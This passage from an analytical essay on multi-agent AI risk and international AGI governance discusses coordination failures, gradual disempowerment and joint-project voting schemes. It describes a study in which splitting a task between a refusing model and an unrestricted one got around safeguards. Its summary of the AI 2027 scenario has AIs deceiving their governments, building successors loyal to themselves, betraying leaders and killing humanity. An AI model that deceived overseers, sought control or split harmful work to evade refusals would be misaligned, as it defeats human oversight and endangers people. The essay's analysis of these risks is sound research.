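Cooperative AI, the study of how AIs and people can work together when their interests differ, has since grown into a research field. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) agree with Critch that aligned and capable AIs can produce disastrous outcomes. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, they argue that this can happen even if the AIs' goals are very similar. They distinguish miscoordination, where agents with the same goal get in each other's way, from conflict, where agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation at other people's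 expense, for example between pricing algorithms.

One of their examples of conflict is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If everybody had such an assistant, each would serve its user faithfully, but nobody could find a table. Restaurants could solve this by charging a deposit, without any change to the AIs. The case is trivial, but it shows that AIs aligned with their users can still leave everyone worse off, and that the remedy may lie in the rules around the AIs.

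To test miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. When paired in 40 simulated scenes, the specialised models failed to clear a path in 31, while models without the special training failed in only 2. Both specialised models had the same goal of letting the ambulance through, and each followed the rules it had learned. The result depends on a mismatch that the researchers built in, and a shared rule would remove it, but it clearly shows a failure that testing either model alone would not reveal.

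They also describe GovSim, a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues in which AI agents share a lake full of fish, a pasture, or an environment that their industries pollute. An agent gains by taking more, but if they all take too much, the resource collapses. Even the most advanced of the 15 models sustained the resource only 54 percent of the time. In another 2024 study, by Rivera and colleagues, AI agents each controlled one of eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated to some degree, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available.

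These results are closer to the Production Web than the driving test is, because the agents have separate interests. They are weak evidence about present systems, since the best models of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2024. A fishing agent that helps to empty the lake has probably failed its own owner too, but the results don't show whether the agents were loyal but stuck, as in the example of the two boards, or just played badly.

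Kosoy's side can therefore predict that such failures will disappear as AIs improve. Hammond and colleagues expect this to be largely true of miscoordination, since agents with the same goal usually only need to communicate. They are less optimistic about conflict, because greater ability may give each side better ways to threaten or outmanoeuvre the other. AIs might solve the disputes people have today but then get into more complicated ones of their own, much as adults can stop children from fighting but still fight each other.

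The number of AIs can matter even when only one person is in charge. The report describes work by Jones and colleagues in which an attacker tried to produce insecure code with two models, a highly capable one that refused harmful requests and a weaker one with few restrictions. Each model alone succeeded less than 3 percent of the time. Splitting the job between them raised the success rate to 43 percent, a danger that certifying each model as safe by itself would not have revealed.

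### Companies that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, which Kulveit wrote with Critch's co-author David Krueger and others, gives a more detailed answer to Christiano's question. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because both need human labour to function. Pay for work has made up about 60 percent of the US economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AIs did the work, most people would lose their main source of income and much of their influence as customers. Companies could then grow by selling to other automated companies. Each AI could meet its own goals while the whole economy moved away from what people want.

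Shareholders would still have an income, at least at first. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich through shares or state payments while losing influence over what the economy is for. In a worse case, automated industries outbid people for land and energy. The paper mentions the English landed aristocracy, who owned a great deal before the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats didn't starve, though, and most other people eventually became much better off, so losing relative power isn't always a disaster.

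State payments could also create a new problem, because citizens would be protecting themselves from the companies by becoming dependent on the government. A government that taxes AI companies to support its citizens no longer depends on those citizens for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with oil-rich states, which can often ignore their people.

In a forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, a critic asked how the shareholders lost their purchasing power, much as Christiano had four years earlier. The critic also wondered what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everybody was starving. The paper describes some pressures on politics, such as lobbying by automated companies and the ability of police forces to prevent protests, but it doesn't follow one group of shareholders from wealth to helplessness, which the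 critic wanted to see.

A possible answer is that most AIs will work for companies and governments, and that these institutions serve people less faithfully than they appear to. A company may pursue a high share price even when its shareholders would prefer clean air. An AI perfectly aligned with the company would then pursue the share price too, and more effectively. This complicates the 2020 grid, which counts a united institution as one human stakeholder. If an institution can keep operating without serving anyone in particular, a world with thousands of nominal principals might have very few humans in charge.

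*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the assumption that handing decisions to AIs is bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and aligned AIs might look after their interests better than they can. There may also be more time to respond to a gradual loss of influence than to a coup or an AI takeover, where powerful opponents would resist correction. The point about time is persuasive for the early stages. In the Production Web, though, people lose their leverage despite having plenty of time, because they come to depend on the companies before they recognise the danger.

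People might also fight back much sooner. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out conflict and collective action, and include only the feedback that makes matters worse. Societies interpret new technologies and organise against them, sometimes before they arrive. This is a good reason to doubt that people would become helpless without a fight. But *Gradual Disempowerment* does address why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. Resistance can also be dangerous. In Critch's third version, governments could shut down the companies only by going to war with them and with the people who depend on them.

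### What each side would have to show

The dispute depends on whether problems of collective action get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author raised this question in the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* and was unsure of the answer. The co-author gave the example of neighbouring states in an arms race that all have brilliant AI diplomats. The diplomats might end the race, but they might instead compete to make binding threats first, or a state with a weaker diplomat might refuse a complicated treaty for fear of a trap.

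Christiano, Kosoy and Shulman would have to show that loyal AIs can make deals that rivals will keep, and make them early enough. Good advice from the AIs wouldn't be enough, since the boards in Critch's story receive a warning and ignore it. Their case would be stronger if more capable agents kept a shared resource going more often than less capable ones, especially when some agents had a head start or could cheat in secret.

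Critch and *Gradual Disempowerment* would have to identify the decisions by which a loyal AI leaves its owners worse off, and explain why no deal prevents them. They would also need evidence that companies lose a lot by continuing to look after people, because Christiano's arithmetic suggests the loss would be small. If capable agents that can talk to each other and sign binding agreements still ruined a resource they all needed, that would strongly support their view.

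An experiment could also separate the effect of the number of AIs from the effect of the number of owners. Researchers could give the same hundred AIs the same fishing lake twice, once working for a single owner and once for a hundred competing owners. If the fish survived only under the single owner, the number of AIs couldn't be the cause of the collapse. If the fish died out both times, the AIs would be failing to coordinate even without rival owners, and agreements between owners wouldn't be enough to save the lake.

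## One AI project shared by many states

Governments that fear a race between their AIs could build one AI together instead. This would be multi/single delegation on a very large scale, with several states controlling a single leading project. Critch and Krueger remark that it might be wise to develop at most one very powerful AI, which leaves open who should control it. Plans for joint projects differ most in who could vote, who could veto and who could switch the machines off.

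### What Intelsat's members could block

People who want a joint project often suggest copying the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest another precedent in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat began in 1964, when the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia agreed to jointly own a global system of communications satellites. The United States could have built one alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and a network that reached poor countries, which the phone company AT&T had little commercial reason to serve.

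Members invested money, paid to use the satellites and received a return. A private American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other firms to build it. Each member's votes depended on how much it was expected to use the satellites, which gave the United States 60.1 percent. New members would dilute everyone's votes, but they could never hold more than 17 percent between them, and the United States was guaranteed at least 50.5 percent. (These figures don't quite fit together, since 60.1 percent reduced by 17 percent is 49.9 percent.)

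The other members could therefore never outvote the United States, but they could sometimes stop it. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. On some matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent if members hadn't agreed within 60 days, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

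The Americans got these favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. The new agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent and took management of the system away from COMSAT.

### Nine founders and a kill switch

MacAskill based a detailed plan on this history in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The United States would own 52 percent of the project, and the other eight would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that haven't attacked a member or trained very large models without permission. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent, but only countries would vote. The project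 would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build the AI, and members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project.

The United States could settle most questions alone. But major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Any four of the nine founders could therefore block a major decision.

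MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out the rule about founders and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. If companies bought shares that carried no votes, the United States would hold a larger fraction of the remaining votes. Once 22 percent of the shares were non-voting, it would have 52 votes out of 78, or exactly two-thirds, and could make major decisions by itself. A treaty could prevent this by fixing the American vote at 52 percent or by restoring the rule about founders.

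Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that six would have to agree to unlock them. MacAskill includes both measures in case the United States tries to seize the project after it has built AGI. He doesn't specify whether one leader could use a kill switch alone, which would let New Zealand halt everything, or whether several would have to act together, which would leave a lone objector with no protection.

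The plan also copies Intelsat's promise to renegotiate, with a deadline of five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's members could safely wait for better terms because satellites didn't give the United States the power to refuse them forever, but AGI might. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario in which AI improves so fast that the first project to build AGI determines what happens next for the whole world. In that case, renegotiating five years later would be too late, because the project would already have made the most important decisions under the temporary voting rules.

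### Selling shares to the world

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes sharing ownership of AGI development through the stock market. In one version, a single American company, "AGI Corp", sells shares to people and governments everywhere, including rivals such as China. No country could own more than a limit of perhaps 20 percent. Bostrom calls this version OGI-1 and a version with several companies OGI-N, and doesn't choose between them. He thus treats the number of companies and the spread of ownership as separate questions.

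Some shares could carry 1 vote, others 10 and others 1,000. The 1,000-vote shares might go to key parties as founders' shares. Bostrom gives these numbers only as illustrations and would like votes to be spread widely, but under such a scheme an investor's share of the votes could differ greatly from their share of the profits. If one investor held 1 percent of the shares, with 1,000 votes each, and everyone else's shares had 1 vote each, that investor would have about 91 percent of the votes.

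Bostrom argues that this arrangement would be fairer than an AI owned by the US government. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). A national project would score about 0.96 even if all Americans had an equal stake, because 95.8 percent of the world's people would have none. Share ownership worldwide scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92. The comparison is reasonable for profits but much less so for control, because the shares with 1,000 votes could make voting power far more unequal than ownership.

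The US government could still forbid AGI Corp to release a product, or stop it from developing more advanced models until it met safety standards. It would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell their shares. Foreign governments could vote their shares, ban products at home and, as a last resort, seize any data centres on their territory. Bostrom also mentions giving a set number of parties the means to disable the hardware together. Without something like this, China might be unable to stop the company even if it owned a fifth of it.

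The main attraction of shared ownership is that property law already exists and investors know how to use it, whereas a new international body could take years to set up. Shareholders in many countries would also have a reason to defend the company against seizure. But shared ownership doesn't ensure that there is only one project. Bostrom accepts that China might still continue with its own, because the United States could restrict exports of the best AI.

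### Should Western companies merge their projects?

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered how a more limited merger would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

Merging would end the race between Western companies, though teams inside the new project could still compete. The benefit might be small, since regulation could also restrain a race, and rivals sometimes make each other safer by testing each other's systems. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling computing power could give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the Americans down by blockading Taiwan. A larger project might also be more bureaucratic. Leaders who had justified it as a way to beat China would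 find it hard to defend a pause.

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on them. It would also be a more tempting target, and spies might attack it sooner. If it employed more people than the separate companies would have, spies could also have more ways in. Hadshar and Davidson think its model weights would be more difficult to steal but thieves would try harder to steal them, and they don't know which effect would be larger.

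They are more confident that merging would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose a hidden loyalty or other malpractice. Without competitors, the project wouldn't have to sell its best AI to the public to survive. It would probably also work more closely with the government, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. Rules could require the project to license its models and limit its political activity, but a monopoly would sell only as much as the rules required, and the rules could change. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that would reliably stop such a powerful project from ignoring its rules. They concluded that merging would probably do more harm than good, though they were very uncertain.

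Only part of this conclusion depends on having a single controller. If nine governments had real control of the merged project, no president could direct it alone. But there would still be no independent developer with equally good AI, and no competing seller to bring prices down. If a president instead took command of five separate companies, their five AIs would still be separately trained, but the president could use all of them.

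The blogger Beren argued in January 2026 that a world with many AIs has advantages. If no AI can take over, developers can learn from what goes wrong with the first one and do better with the second. AI researchers in 2015 would probably have failed to align GPT-4 without seeing earlier systems like it. Racing also matters less if a company that comes second loses only some of its market share. If defence is about as easy as attack, or easier, the other AIs can contain one that goes wrong.

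An opponent could answer that every extra project adds another chance of disaster. If each of five projects had an independent 5 percent chance of building an AI that escaped human control, the chance of at least one escape would be about 23 percent. As with the million nearly reliable AIs, the danger depends on whether the other AIs could contain one that escaped, and a lone AI would have no others to contain it. Beren's point about learning from mistakes doesn't require rival owners, because a consortium could build several AIs in turn and learn from each, as long as the first mistake was survivable.

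The arguments about merging therefore depend on different numbers:

| Argument | The number that matters most |
|---|---|
| One training error could affect everything | separately trained AIs |
| Rivals can expose a hidden loyalty | independent developers |
| Competition gives the public better access | companies selling advanced AI |
| Fear of losing makes people neglect safety | rival controllers |
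| A leader could use the AI to seize power | people whose consent the leader needs |
| A committee might be unable to act | controllers who have a veto |

### Who is in control in *AI 2027*?

The number of people in control can also change as AI advances. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. At first, OpenBrain's leaders direct hundreds of thousands of copies of their best model. After a leak reveals that the newest model, Agent-4, may be misaligned, a committee of about ten company leaders and government officials takes charge. The story then splits into two endings.

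In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs its successor to be loyal to it. The committee still meets and gives orders, but no human controls the system. The American and Chinese AIs later recommend that both countries replace them with a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, supposedly for everyone's benefit. The two governments think they are sharing control of one AI, but humans have already lost control. Consensus-1 is actually a compromise between the two AIs' aims, and it kills humanity.

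In the "slowdown" ending, the president gives OpenBrain most of the other leading American companies' computing power, much as in the merger that Hadshar and Davidson analysed. OpenBrain builds safer models, and the committee stays in control of them. China's AI helps to negotiate a peace treaty with the United States but secretly betrays China's leaders in return for resources of its own, and their government later falls. Only the American side controls its AI, although the treaty again appears to be between two governments with an AI each.

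This is the better ending, yet about ten people have enough power to end American democracy. They allow a mostly fair election, but *AI 2027* says they would sooner or later have to give up that power or use it. So keeping the AI under human control doesn't settle how many humans should share that control. Beren counts *AI 2027* among stories about a single all-powerful AI, even though he describes one outcome as two AIs splitting the world. In the race ending, there is a single all-powerful AI only after Consensus-1 replaces them both.

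### Two governments and many AIs

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), a scenario also known as Plan A, describes the future Kokotajlo's group would prefer. The group wants the major powers to agree to spread the arrival of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains how the deal would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

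The United States and China would jointly control the supply of advanced chips and move nearly all existing ones into data centres that both countries could inspect. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would still train and sell their own AIs, but only up to a limit on capability. The two governments would raise this limit together, then hold it for years at about the level of the most brilliant humans while researchers worked on alignment. Other countries would receive data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth, but little or no vote.

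There would be many AIs and many owners, but two governments would set the limits for all of them. If both governments had to agree to raise the limits, each could veto more powerful AI. That would give China more control than a one-fifth share of AGI Corp would.

The plan assumes both sides will try to cheat. Kokotajlo's group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A much more efficient algorithm could invalidate this estimate. In the forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant imagined that both governments knew of such an algorithm and could each secretly run superintelligent AIs. The deal would then survive only if each government feared misalignment enough to hold back even though the other might not.

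Alexander also doubts that the deal could last for generations. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026. In the scenario, the countries therefore use the time the deal gives them to make AIs they can trust, and around 2040 they give those AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Presidents would still make policy, but an AI could refuse to launch a missile. The number of human controllers for that decision would be zero, as it is when Consensus-1 takes over. The two cases differ in whether the AIs are aligned, which the number of controllers doesn't measure.

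### Does sharing control make a singleton safe?

A consortium that no outsider could resist would itself be a singleton, but sharing control would make it harder for one leader to misuse the AI. Suppose each of MacAskill's nine founders has a leader with an independent 10 percent chance of wanting to use the AI to seize power. If the American president can decide alone, the risk is 10 percent. If the president needs five other founders to agree, the chance that the president and at least five other leaders all want to seize power is less than 1 in 10,000. The true risk would be higher, because leaders can bribe or threaten each other and the same political movement can sweep several countries. But requiring more people's consent still protects against misuse, for the same reason that a coup is harder when it needs many participants.

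The protection covers only the decisions that founders vote on. The core of the plan, according to Forethought, is to give other countries influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. This makes the United States more likely to join, but it also gives the country an opportunity to capture the project. For example, the Americans might choose who checks the training data and overlook a hidden loyalty. MacAskill wants rules against AIs that are loyal to one country, but the rules can't help until somebody finds the loyalty. Dividing the weights among nine founders wouldn't help either if they all agreed to unlock a model that already had a hidden loyalty. Intelsat's manager, COMSAT, had a similar head start because it had ordered the first satellite before the members signed their agreement.

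If six founders had to approve a new model, a deadlock would keep it in the laboratory, but requiring six to approve a withdrawal would let a deadlock leave a dangerous model running. MacAskill lists deployment as a major decision but doesn't list withdrawal, so the United States might be able to keep a model running against the wishes of every other member, unless those members used the kill switches. Letting any three founders withdraw a model would solve this problem, though those three could then threaten to shut everything down unless the others met their demands.

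Founders could also fall out after the project succeeded. A formula for combining their aims might shift influence towards whichever country's forecasts proved correct, as in Critch and Russell's theorem, and countries that lost influence might want to leave. If the United States left, it would still have half of the data centres and probably the company that built the AI. The others could use their kill switches and refuse to unlock the weights, but American engineers would know how to build a similar system. One shared project would become several rival ones, and the race would start again with more capable AI. The kill switches would also be a much weaker threat if the United States had already used the AI to develop weapons that worked without it.

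Some governments may prefer to share a project that competes with the American one. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht describes a joint project of middle powers, most likely liberal democracies, and expects that the United States might pressure them to stop. France, Germany and the European Commission planned to launch a joint non-profit initiative in early 2026, according to CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*. Both plans would share control among several states and increase the number of AI projects.

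Countries outside the founding group could receive a lot from a shared AI and still have no control over it. Less than a tenth of the world's people live in MacAskill's nine founding countries. He calls the selection unjust but thinks it may be the only feasible way to put any international limit on American control. If every country were in good standing, India's portion of the reserved shares would be about 0.9 percent. A seat on the board requires more than 1 percent of the investment, so India would have to invest to get one.

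A country that stayed outside the project would get cheap access to some of the AIs, a share of the profits and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty. It would have no kill switch and no part of the encrypted weights. If the United States and five other founders decided to break the promise, the country could protest or stop trading with them. But to remain in good standing, it would have stopped training its own frontier models, giving up one of its best means of resisting.
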